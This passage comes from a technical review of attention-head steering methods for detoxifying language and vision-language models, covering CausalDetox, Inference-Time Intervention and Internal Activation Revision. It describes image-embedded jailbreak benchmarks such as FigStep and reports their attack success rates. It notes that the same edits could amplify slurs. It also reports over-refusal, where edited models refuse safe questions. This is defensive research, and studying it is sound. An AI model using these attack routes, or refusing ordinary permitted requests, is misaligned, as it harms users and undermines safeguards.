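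Basile and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms, warning that an incomplete or noisy word list can make the method select the wrong heads. They name two other limitations. SOMP assumes that a head's output is a sum of word directions, but a head may represent things in ways that such a sum does not capture. The edit also multiplies everything a head writes by the same number, at every position and for every input, whether or not anything toxic is about to appear.

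Head Pursuit suggests that later work could edit heads only at certain positions, such as the visual tokens but not the text. In principle, an edit confined to the visual tokens might stop an image from provoking obscene language while leaving the model free to quote or discuss offensive text that a user has typed. It would not reduce toxicity that comes from the text itself.

The method can also make targeted words more common. Multiplying the sentiment heads by 5 made sentiment words four to five times as common, and nothing in the procedure prevents someone from doing the same with a list of slurs. Basile and colleagues did not try this, but they warn that people could use such edits to amplify or conceal content.

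## CausalDetox: choosing heads by a causal score in text-only models

CausalDetox makes a language model less toxic by steering a few dozen of its attention heads. It ranks heads by an estimate of how much toxicity depends on each one, whereas Head Pursuit picks them by the words their outputs correspond to. Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *ToViLaG*) published the method in 2026. They tested it on four text-only models and compared it mainly with an older method that picks the heads whose activity best predicts toxicity. An earlier paper, *Mind Your Manners* (Pettyjohn, Hudson and colleagues, 2024), also edited toxic heads. It subtracted toxic-word directions from single heads of GPT-2 Small, which cut measured toxicity by about 29% and raised perplexity by 5%.

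### Heads that predict and heads that produce

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the older method, to make models more truthful. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for every head. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is true from the head's output at the end of the question and answer. In LLaMA-7B, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than chance. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs in a "truthful" direction at every step of generation.

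Let $z$ be a head's mixture of value vectors before the output matrix $W_O$ acts on it. The edited head then adds

$$a = W_O\,(z + \alpha\,\sigma\,v)$$

where $v$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The shift is the same for every input, so a developer can fold it into the model's fixed bias terms at almost no running cost. In Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues found the number of heads and the strength by trying many values, and *LocUS* (2026) notes that later work on steering heads still sets both by hand or by such a search.

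An accurate probe shows only that a head carries information about truth or toxicity. For example, a head that tracks the mood of a user's message will produce different outputs for insulting and polite messages, so a probe trained on those outputs will be accurate. But if later layers use that signal only to choose punctuation, changing it will not remove an insult from the reply.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B with a probe for truthfulness. They split the model's activations into thousands of learned features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features from both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that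 mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Steering heads chosen by probe accuracy can also backfire. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering the heads that best separated correct from incorrect solutions cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.8% to 23.6%. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), one Llama head predicted the label with 78.5% accuracy, but steering the selected heads brought no gain. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for selected heads over random ones. None of these experiments concerns toxicity, but they give good reason to look for a better criterion than probe accuracy.

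### Necessity, sufficiency and both

Wang and colleagues use the probability of necessity and sufficiency. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) adapted it from work by Judea Pearl. Let $Z$ be a possible cause and $Y$ an outcome, and let $Y(Z=z)$ be the outcome that setting $Z$ to $z$ would have produced.

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns cases in which both the cause and the outcome are present. It is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause:

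$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y \mid Z = z,\ Y = y\big)$$

In a lit room, the main fuse has a probability of necessity of one, because pulling it would darken the room.

The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns cases in which both are absent. It is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(Z = z) = y \mid Z \neq z,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

In a dark room with working power, switching on a lamp always lights the room, so the lamp's probability of sufficiency is one. But the lamp may not be necessary, because the room stays lit without it if a second lamp is on. The fuse may not be sufficient, because putting it back doesn't light the room when every lamp is switched off.

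The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the outcome depends on the cause in both directions:

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y,\ Y(Z = z) = y\big)$$

A head has a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of one if the text is always toxic when the head is active and never toxic when it is removed. If two heads each produced the same insult, neither would have a high PNS, because removing one would leave the other to make the text toxic.

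### From observed activations to a score

Nobody can observe the same text both with and without a head's contribution in a single run, so the PNS has to be bounded or estimated. Wang and Jordan start from a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{PNS} \geq P\big(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z)\big) - P\big(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(Z\neq z)\big)$$

Here "do" means setting the value rather than observing it. If 40% of texts would be toxic with a head switched on and 25% with it switched off, then at least 15% would be toxic only with it on. This bound is exact if switching the head off never makes a non-toxic text toxic. A real head outputs a vector and has no on-off switch, so "off" means any other value it might have taken.

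Wang and colleagues estimate both terms from recorded activations rather than by editing each head and generating text, so they have to account for context. A hostile prompt may change the output of hundreds of heads and also accompany toxic text, so a head can correlate with toxicity without contributing to it. To infer this shared influence, called a confounder, they train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on the heads' activations. The 32 numbers in the compressed version, $c_i$, represent the context of text $i$.

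For each head they then fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from the head's output $z_i$ and the context $c_i$, with coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Let $s_i = \beta^\top(z_i - \bar z)$ be the head's part of the prediction for text $i$ and $r_i = \gamma^\top(c_i - \bar c)$ the context's part, where bars denote averages. The score is

$$\log \mathrm{PNS} \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma_Y^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^2 + 2 s_i r_i\right) + \text{constant}$$

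where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. The heads with the highest scores are the ones that CausalDetox steers.

Each term in the sum equals $(s_i + r_i)^2 - r_i^2$, so the score measures how much adding the head's part to the context's part increases the spread of the predictions. The score still relies on a prediction of toxicity, though one that adjusts for context. If a head only repeats information already in the context, $\beta$ and the score should both be near zero.

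A drawback of the second term is that two heads with equally large adjusted effects can get very different scores, with the higher score going to the head whose signal is more positively correlated with the context's. Suppose the context's part is always 2 or −2 and the head's part is always 1 or −1. If the two always have the same sign, each text adds $1 + 4 = 5$ to the sum. If they are unrelated, each text adds 1 on average.

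### What the estimate assumes

Wang and Jordan prove that observed data can identify the bound if the data determine the context exactly, every value of the cause remains possible in every context, and the data cover the full range of those values. They also assume that the input causes the label and that the parts of the input are related only through the shared context.

These assumptions fit attention heads poorly. Heads in later layers take as input what earlier heads have added to the residual stream, so heads influence one another directly. The labels don't fit well either. Wang and Jordan assume an annotator who looks at a picture and labels it, so the picture causes the label. The labels in CausalDetox appear to belong to the model's input sentences. The wording of a sentence determines both its label and the head's output, and changing the head's output would not change the label.

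Wang and colleagues checked that the inferred context stays stable when they encode the same held-out texts repeatedly, but this stability does not show that the context captures the right influences. They describe the score as a principled way to select components and do not claim to have fully identified causes inside the model.

A related method, the deconfounder, also infers hidden confounders from many observed causes, and its value is disputed. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, repeated every published analysis for which data were available and found no consistent advantage over plain regression. In a study of film revenue, both methods attributed $15.5 billion to Stan Lee's brief cameos. Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, respond to different critics and argue that those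 critics' counterexamples violate the theory's assumptions. Wang and Jordan use the inferred context for a somewhat different purpose, so the criticism of the deconfounder does not refute their score, but it suggests judging the selected heads by the effects of editing them.

### Three ways to use the selected heads

The simplest way to use the selected heads is to steer them with a global vector, as in inference-time intervention. For each head, Wang and colleagues average the difference between its outputs on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. They add this average, scaled by $\alpha\sigma$, to the head's output for every prompt.

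A local steering vector depends on the prompt. The method finds the $k$ stored examples most similar to the prompt and averages their non-toxic-minus-toxic differences, giving closer examples more weight. It then mixes the result with the global vector:

$$v_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,v_{\text{global}}$$

The idea is that a racist generalisation and a personal insult may call for different corrections.

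The third use is fine-tuning, which permanently changes the weights of the selected heads. The training raises the heads' PNS scores and penalises drifting too far from the original model's predictions. Wang and colleagues hope to concentrate toxicity in these heads and separate it from other content. It is not obvious why this alone should make the model less toxic, since the objective rewards heads for carrying information about toxicity and does not directly penalise toxic output.

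### Four models and three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. Each model continued sentences from three datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about social groups, Implicit Hate contains hate speech written by people, and ParaDetox pairs rude sentences with polite human rewrites. For ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, the researchers had Vicuna-13B write a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence. They selected heads and computed vectors on one half of the data, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

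The table gives the average score from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1. Both edits use global steering vectors and differ in how they choose the heads.

| Dataset | Model | Unedited | Probe-selected heads | PNS-selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| ToxiGen | Vicuna-7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| ToxiGen | Mistral-7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 |
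| ToxiGen | Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 |
| Implicit Hate | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| Implicit Hate | Vicuna-7B | 0.228 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| Implicit Hate | Mistral-7B | 0.236 | 0.217 | 0.194 |
| Implicit Hate | Qwen-7B | 0.283 | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| ParaDetox | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |
| ParaDetox | Vicuna-7B | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| ParaDetox | Mistral-7B | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
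| ParaDetox | Qwen-7B | 0.456 | 0.435 | 0.381 |

The causal score did better than probe-based selection in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage is modest, between 0.01 and 0.05, and in six comparisons it is smaller than the reported spread of the probe-based result. Much of the total reduction comes from steering heads, whichever method selects them. For LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen, probe selection lowered toxicity by 0.042, and causal selection lowered it by a further 0.025.

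The text usually stayed readable. On ToxiGen, LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity barely changed when PNS-selected heads were edited, but rose from 13.0 to 19.4 with probe-selected ones. GPT-4o-mini, which rated fluency from 0 to 2, gave the other three models somewhat lower ratings after the causal edit. Vicuna-7B's rating, for instance, fell from 1.59 to 1.37.

Two of the paper's authors also rated 60 continuations from LLaMA-3-8B under each condition, without knowing which method had produced them. The average share rated toxic was 0.240 for the unedited model, 0.203 with probe selection and 0.184 with causal selection. Wang and colleagues describe the last figure as a 23.3% reduction, but on 60 outputs that is about three fewer toxic texts, and the two selection methods differ by about one. The raters disagreed about toxicity on 13% of outputs, or about eight in 60. The averages also don't quite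 fit the design, because two yes-or-no ratings of 60 texts can average 0.233 or 0.242, but not 0.240.

### More heads and stronger steering

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the strength. These are the ParaDetox results for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.3 | 1.28 |
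| 18 | 10 | 0.298 | 14.5 | 1.24 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

Steering 72 heads at strength 10 almost eliminated toxicity, but fluency fell to 0.45, so much of the output was close to gibberish. Ranked only by a toxicity classifier's scores, this setting would have been the best by far. Steering only 36 heads at the same strength still lowered fluency to 0.79.

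The paper's discussion does not match these results. It says that going from 18 to 72 heads reduced LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity from 0.263 to 0.145, but those figures come from Implicit Hate. On ParaDetox, the same change at strength 5 reduced toxicity only from 0.386 to 0.323. The paper also says that adding heads consistently helped Vicuna-7B, but at strength 5 its ParaDetox toxicity fell from 0.376 with 10 heads to 0.348 with 18, then rose to 0.358 with 36. Qwen-7B did best with 36 heads and worse with 72.

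The recommended range of 18 or 36 heads at strength 5 also doesn't suit every model. With 18 heads at that strength, Mistral-7B's perplexity on ParaDetox rose from 9.4 to 71.8 and its fluency fell to 0.30. Wang and colleagues used only 5 heads for Mistral in the main comparison. They report this search only for PNS-selected heads, so probe selection might have done better with settings tuned for it.

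### Tests of the selection

Wang and colleagues tested necessity most directly by removing the outputs of the top-ranked heads in LLaMA-3-8B, without steering, and measuring toxicity on ToxiGen. Removing 36 PNS-selected heads lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209. Removing 36 probe-selected heads lowered it only to 0.239, and removing 12 of them raised it to 0.258. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 16.1 with the 36 PNS-selected heads removed and to 30.5 with the 36 probe-selected heads removed. The PNS-selected heads seem to contribute more to toxic text, though removing all 36 still left more than four-fifths of the measured toxicity. The experiment does not test sufficiency, which would require activating the heads in harmless text to see whether it turned toxic.

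Wang and colleagues tested random heads as a control, using local steering vectors with 36 heads. Toxicity was 0.245 with random heads, 0.204 with probe-selected heads and 0.173 with PNS-selected heads, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. But this setting was favourable, since it was the only one of the five local settings they tried with 36 heads at strength 5 that brought toxicity below the global vector's 0.183.

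Another control is harder to interpret. When the researchers shuffled the non-toxic examples so that they no longer matched the toxic ones, toxicity returned to 0.248. But according to the printed formula, the shuffled vector is a plain average of differences, which equals the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean however the examples are paired. Shuffling cannot change that average, so something else must have differed in the experiment.

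Without steering, fine-tuning 18 heads lowered LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity on ToxiGen from 0.250 to 0.220, and fine-tuning 36 lowered it to 0.231. Steering the 36 fine-tuned heads lowered it to 0.169, slightly lower than with steering alone. Steering vectors made from ToxiGen worked almost as well on the other two datasets as vectors made from those datasets.

The method had little effect on a larger model, Vicuna-13B, whose toxicity started at 0.213 and ended between 0.204 and 0.215, depending on the setting. It also lowered the four smaller models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points at the settings used in the main comparison.

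### Searching layers instead of heads

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* selects whole attention or MLP layers. For each layer, the researchers average the activations on toxic prompts and on neutral prompts, then add up the absolute differences between the two averages. They scale down the layers with the largest totals. Like a probe, this measure identifies where activations differ between toxic and neutral prompts, but those layers may not cause the toxic replies.

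The highest-scoring layers varied between the five small models in the study. In Qwen2.5 they were mostly early MLP layers, while in Gemma 2B the later attention layers stood out. A second method in the study selects layers by gradients and edits their weights. When the researchers applied it to MLP layers, the classifier PolyGuard flagged 6.4 percentage points fewer responses from TinyLlama and 5.6 points fewer from Llama 3.2 3B. Editing attention layers instead raised the figures by 4.6 and 3.6 points, although results improved when measured with another classifier, LlamaGuard. CausalDetox considers only attention heads, so it could miss much of what these MLP edits change. But editing a whole attention layer changes useful heads along with toxic ones, so choosing heads carefully might still help despite the poor results for whole layers.

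### What image input would require

Internal Activation Revision applies similar steering to heads when an image is present, but it is designed to produce safe answers to harmful requests. To show that CausalDetox reduces toxic captions, researchers would first have to score heads using a vision-language model's own descriptions of images, labeled for toxicity. They could then check whether the same heads rank highly for both images and text.

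Paired examples would be harder to make for vision-language models. A rude sentence usually has a polite paraphrase with much the same meaning, but a photograph of a beating has no harmless version with the same content. Researchers could keep the photograph fixed and pair a toxic caption with a neutral one, but the resulting vector might capture the wording of the captions and miss whatever in the picture prompts the model to write them. The inferred context would also have to account for what the image shows, or the score might be high for heads that merely detect violence or nudity.

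Researchers could then use a LLaVA model built on Vicuna to run the same captioning test that is still needed for Head Pursuit. They would compare heads selected by PNS with heads selected by probes or at random.

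## Internal Activation Revision: steering heads toward safe answers when an image is present

*Internal Activation Revision* (Qing Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) steers attention heads in a vision-language model so that it refuses harmful requests that come with an image. It adapts the steering formula of *Inference-Time Intervention* (Kenneth Li and colleagues). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, its best edit cut the attack success rate on SafeBench, a set of harmful instructions, from 70.0% to 22.5%, but accuracy on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 70.8% to 63.7%.

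### Why images weaken refusal

The researchers first tested whether a single attention head's output still differs between harmful and harmless requests when an image is present. For each head, they trained a probe, a small network with two hidden layers, to label requests as safe or unsafe from the head's output at the last token. The training data came from 1,336 text requests. The harmless ones included questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo.

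About 85% of the heads had probes that were more than 80% accurate on a second set of text requests, made up of 500 ordinary instructions and 500 harmful ones from SafeBench. But the probes for nearly all heads did no better than chance on 1,000 requests with images. Half of these requests came from the image version of SafeBench, which puts the harmful instruction into the picture as text, and half from a dataset called VLGuard.

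The VLGuard half should have supplied the harmless requests, but Li and colleagues describe it as an equal mix of two subsets, Safe-Unsafe and Unsafe. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VLGuard, uses both subsets to test refusal. Safe-Unsafe pairs harmless pictures with harmful instructions, and Unsafe contains harmful pictures. If Li and colleagues' description is right, nearly all 1,000 requests were harmful, and a probe that recognised every one of them as harmful would score 50%, the same as guessing. The description may be a mistake, since VLGuard also has a subset of harmless pictures with harmless instructions.

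*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared requests that included an image with the same requests with the image replaced by a caption, which kept the content roughly the same. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, linear probes classified the caption versions as safe or unsafe with about 90% accuracy, but the image versions with only about 60%. With images, the probes labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

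A constant shift could explain part of this. Suppose a probe labels a request unsafe when some coordinate exceeds 2, and adding an image lowers that coordinate by 3 for every request. The probe will then label almost everything safe, even if harmful requests still have higher values than harmless ones. If the shift were the only problem, a new probe trained on image requests would fix it, but when Zou and colleagues trained one, its accuracy reached only about 65%. Images therefore seem to make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, as well as shifting their activations.

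Even blank images moved the activations toward the safe side. The shift was also related to behaviour: its cosine similarity with the safe direction was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Zou and colleagues then removed the part of the shift that lay along this direction:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

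Here $s$ points from the average activation on harmful text requests to the average on harmless ones. On FigStep, an attack that writes harmful instructions into images, this edit cut the attack's success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 8.5%, with almost no loss on two tests of visual ability. This is good evidence that the shift matters. However, the formula sets the activation's component along $s$ to its value in the caption version, so some of the benefit may come from a caption that spells out the hidden instruction in plain text.

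These models also comply because training a language model on images can weaken its refusals, even when the request contains no image. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions in a text-only test, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, answered 26.5%. Removing training examples that a safety classifier had flagged lowered LLaVA's figure only to 22.5%.

The content of the picture also matters. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that LLaVA-1.5 answered only about 5% of requests about illegal activity when the picture was irrelevant, but far more when it was relevant. A shift in activations common to all images can't fully explain that difference.

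### The edit

The edit enters at the same point as in *Inference-Time Intervention*, between a head's mixture of value vectors, $z_h$, and its block of the output matrix, $W_O^h$. If $x$ is the residual stream entering the layer, the edited attention step gives

$$x' = x + \sum_h W_O^h\,(z_h + \alpha\,\theta_h\, r_h)$$

Each head has its own revision vector $r_h$, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\theta_h$ is 1 for edited heads and 0 for the rest. The layer's MLP runs after the edit, so it takes the altered residual stream as input. The coarser layer-level edit instead adds one vector to the residual stream after the MLP.

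Li and colleagues tried two ways of computing the vector. The first takes the difference between the average output on positive (safe) examples and the average output on negative (unsafe) examples. The second trains a probe to separate the two kinds of examples and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

Internal Activation Revision also tests three kinds of contrast examples. Multi-Response uses 200 harmful image requests from VLGuard, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. In one request, the user provides a picture and asks for a post based on it that incites violence. The positive example is an apology and a refusal, and the negative example is the hateful post. Text-Response does the same with 200 text-only requests. Multi-Instruction leaves out the answers and compares 100 harmless image requests with 100 harmful ones.

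Suppose a head's output has two dimensions. On two refusals it is $(1,4)$ and $(3,4)$, which average $(2,4)$, and on two harmful answers it is $(3,1)$ and $(5,1)$, which average $(4,1)$. The difference of means is

$$r = (2,4) - (4,1) = (-2,3)$$

If the head outputs $(4,2)$ during a harmful answer, an edit with strength 1 changes this to $(2,5)$, close to the refusals. Strength 2 changes it to $(0,8)$, well beyond them. The edit adds the same vector when the request is harmless, because the formula doesn't check for harm. A probe could separate these four examples by the second coordinate alone, with a boundary halfway between 1 and 4. Its direction would be $(0,1)$, which ignores the difference in the first coordinate.

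### Which way the vector points

Li and colleagues write that the vector points from the positive mean to the negative mean. This must be a mistake for the two methods that use answers. In the example above, the vector would be $(2,-3)$, and adding it would move the head's output from $(4,2)$ to $(6,-1)$, away from the refusals. *Inference-Time Intervention* defines the vector the other way round, from the false mean to the truthful mean. Since the edit made answers safer, the researchers presumably added the vector from harmful answers to refusals.

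For Multi-Instruction, however, the printed direction may be right. Its positive examples are harmless requests, so a vector toward them might make a harmful request look safer, which Zou and colleagues think images already do. A vector from harmless to harmful requests should instead encourage refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) add such a vector in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, and it makes models refuse more. Anyone reproducing the method should check the sign separately for each kind of example.

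### Results on three models

The best version edited attention heads, used Multi-Response examples and took the difference of means. The table gives percentages before and after this edit. The first four columns are attack success rates, where lower is safer, and the last two are accuracy. GQA is a test made up of questions about images, and the researchers used only the questions with two possible answers.

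| Model | SafeBench | Safe-Unsafe | Unsafe | MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 20.5 | 68.3 → 23.1 | 76.5 → 23.1 | 70.8 → 63.7 | 75.2 → 75.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.4 → 28.8 | 61.5 → 25.4 | 72.8 → 27.2 | 82.3 → 25.6 | 74.9 → 65.9 | 78.5 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.2 → 23.6 | 53.9 → 22.0 | 64.7 → 23.9 | 73.2 → 24.4 | 71.2 → 64.1 | 77.0 → 76.1 |

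The gains are large and similar across the three models. All three also scored 7 to 9 percentage points lower on ScienceQA, a substantial drop for a defence that should not affect answers to science questions.

Li and colleagues compared the edit with three other defences. AdaShield adds a prompt that tells the model to examine the image and reject unsafe requests. MLLM-Protector uses one trained model to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them. The third is fine-tuning on VLGuard. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

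| Defence | SafeBench | Safe-Unsafe | Unsafe | MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 55.4 | 68.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| AdaShield | 28.5 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| MLLM-Protector | 24.2 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 30.1 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.9 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 35.1 | 61.3 | 75.0 |
| Layer-level edit | 27.9 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 25.5 | 60.8 | 75.0 |
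| Head-level edit | 22.5 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 63.7 | 75.0 |

The head-level edit has the best overall results, but its lead is sometimes very small, and other methods beat it on some measures. Fine-tuning did slightly better on Safe-Unsafe, and AdaShield preserved more ScienceQA accuracy. With Qwen2-VL-7B, MLLM-Protector also did better on SafeBench, scoring 22.0% against the head-level edit's 23.6% (lower is better).

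The comparison probably favours the edit, because the researchers seem to have tuned it on the benchmarks they report. They chose the layer and strength using a composite score that adds the average fall in attack success to three times the average change in accuracy. The printed formula mixes up the safety and helpfulness datasets, but this version reproduces the published scores. The best setting in their search scored 34.35, the same as the final LLaVA-1.5-7B results. Choosing the settings on separate data would have made the test fairer.

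Results for the other defences also depend on the setup. Zou and colleagues tested AdaShield on FigStep, which comes from the same paper as SafeBench, and measured an attack success rate of 12.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They counted refusals by keywords, whereas Li and colleagues used a toxicity scorer, so their results are not directly comparable.

Among the contrast examples, Multi-Response worked best. With head-level edits to LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success on SafeBench was 22.5% with Multi-Response, 34.0% with Multi-Instruction and 41.2% with Text-Response. Li and colleagues suggest that vectors from text capture only part of what matters when an image is present. But the text examples also came from a different dataset, so the missing images may not fully explain the difference. Using the probe direction with Multi-Response gave an attack success rate of 30.4%.

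### The choice of layer and strength

The researchers tested each kind of edit at seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using four strengths. The table gives the best composite score at each layer and the strength that produced it.

| Layer | Layer-level edit | Head-level edit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.4 (strength 2.0) | 9.5 (2.0) |
| 9 | 25.6 (1.5) | 27.5 (2.0) |
| 14 | 20.2 (1.5) | 29.4 (2.0) |
| 19 | 19.0 (1.5) | 34.3 (2.0) |
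| 24 | 15.1 (1.0) | 19.0 (2.0) |
| 29 | 6.4 (1.0) | 12.7 (2.0) |
| 31 | 1.6 (1.0) | 3.1 (2.0) |

Edits to layer 4 did little for safety, and edits from layer 24 onward reduced accuracy. Editing the middle layers gave the best balance of safety and accuracy. At most layers, the score rose with edit strength and then fell as the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in safety.

Strong edits to late layers made the model refuse almost indiscriminately. With strength 2.0 at layer 31, LLaVA-1.5-7B often answered even safe questions with "Sorry, I can't fulfill your request". The layer-level edit there had a composite score of −28.2.

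### How local is it?

The best setting changed 70% of the heads in layer 19, or about 22 of 32, which is only about 2% of all the heads in the language model. Changing 60% of the layer's heads instead of 50% made the model noticeably safer, while going from 70% to 80% reduced accuracy for little gain.

Which heads are edited also doesn't seem to matter much. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell safe answers from unsafe ones when an image was present. From the sixth layer on, the probes' average accuracy stayed above 90%, with little difference between heads. They therefore concentrated on how many heads to edit rather than which ones, and reported no comparison with randomly chosen heads. The results show that layer 19 is a good place to steer LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they do not identify a small group of safety heads.

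Mathematically, the edit is less specific to heads than it looks. Kenneth Li and colleagues pointed out that steering any number of heads in a layer amounts to adding one constant vector to the stream. For the 22 heads in layer 19, that vector is

$$\alpha \sum_h \theta_h\, W_O^h\, r_h$$

The edit leaves the attention weights in layer 19 unchanged, and later layers receive only the sum. It could still work better than the layer-level edit because it comes before the MLP and uses a different direction.

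Selecting heads made more difference in *Inference-Time Intervention*, which ranked heads across the whole model. Steering the selected heads in LLaMA-7B gave a combined score for truthful and informative answers of 42.3%, against 35.4% for steering all heads. Random directions gave 31.2%, barely above the unedited model's 30.5%. Similar controls would make the results for image requests much easier to interpret.

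### Refusal or less toxic text?

The edit mainly steers the model toward refusing. In Multi-Response, the positive examples are refusals and the negative ones are harmful answers, so the vector mixes the difference between refusing and complying with the difference between clean and toxic wording. The examples include no helpful answers without toxic language, which is what a user who wants an ordinary caption needs.

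The test requests also mostly check whether the model complies. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions, including 163 about hate speech and 109 about pornography. Another 708 concern politics or ask for legal, financial or health advice. Xin Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered most of these 708 even without an image, and they count those answers as successful attacks. A model can therefore improve its score by refusing to discuss someone's health or savings, which many users would consider unhelpful.

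Li and colleagues judged safety with Perspective API, which could give a low toxicity score to politely written instructions for making drugs. Lower scores suggest that the edited models wrote less toxic text in response to harmful requests, but they do not show whether the models would write less toxic captions when the request is harmless.

In one published example, the image contains a request for steps to manufacture illegal drugs. At a revision strength of 0.5, the model still describes the process. At 1.0, it also warns of fines and imprisonment. At 2.0, it doesn't explicitly refuse, but it replaces the instructions with a short list of headings about consequences, ethical guidelines and responsible decisions.

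The model may still be able to produce the harmful text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) cites evidence that some safety training redirects a model away from harmful output without fully erasing its toxic representations. Adding a constant vector probably works similarly, since it doesn't change the model's stored knowledge.

The study also does not directly measure over-refusal, so the fall in ScienceQA accuracy could reflect refusals, wrong answers or both. VLGuard's harmless pictures with harmless instructions would have been a natural test.

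### Moving the vectors to other models

Li and colleagues also took the head vectors from LLaVA-1.5-7B and added them to MiniGPT-v2 and InternVL2-8B, whose internal vectors have the same length. Both models reached a best composite score of 28.1, at layer 19, compared with 34.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The transferred vectors had to be added at higher strengths, 3.0 for MiniGPT-v2 and 3.5 for InternVL2-8B.

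This is surprising, because there is no obvious reason for head 5 in one model to do the same job as head 5 in another. MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5 both descend from Llama 2, which may help, but InternVL2-8B uses a different language model. The vectors may capture something general about refusal, or a large push in many directions might have a similar effect. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of how models refuse questions that an image cannot answer, compares its steering vector with random vectors and with vectors from shuffled labels. The same controls could distinguish these explanations.

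### Vectors from text in newer models

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether steering vectors computed only from text work on images in newer models. They applied the vectors to the residual stream rather than to individual heads. Their method adjusts the steering strength to each input and leaves inputs that look safe unchanged, which addresses two weaknesses of steering every input with the same strength.

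In Gemma 3 4B, both safe and unsafe images moved activations toward refusal. Zou and colleagues found the opposite in older models, where images moved activations toward those of safe requests. The direction may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it, but in both studies much of the shift had little to do with whether the image was harmful.

To remove this general effect, D'Incà and colleagues average the activations for randomly coloured images, $\mu$, and subtract the result from the current activation $h$. They then measure how far the remainder points along the refusal direction $d$, and steer only if the result is positive:

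$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha\,\max\big(0,\ (h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\, d$$

They set $\alpha$ so that the activation moves no farther than its distance to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted and one for refused text requests. They also choose the layer using text and the coloured images, so they need no harmful pictures.

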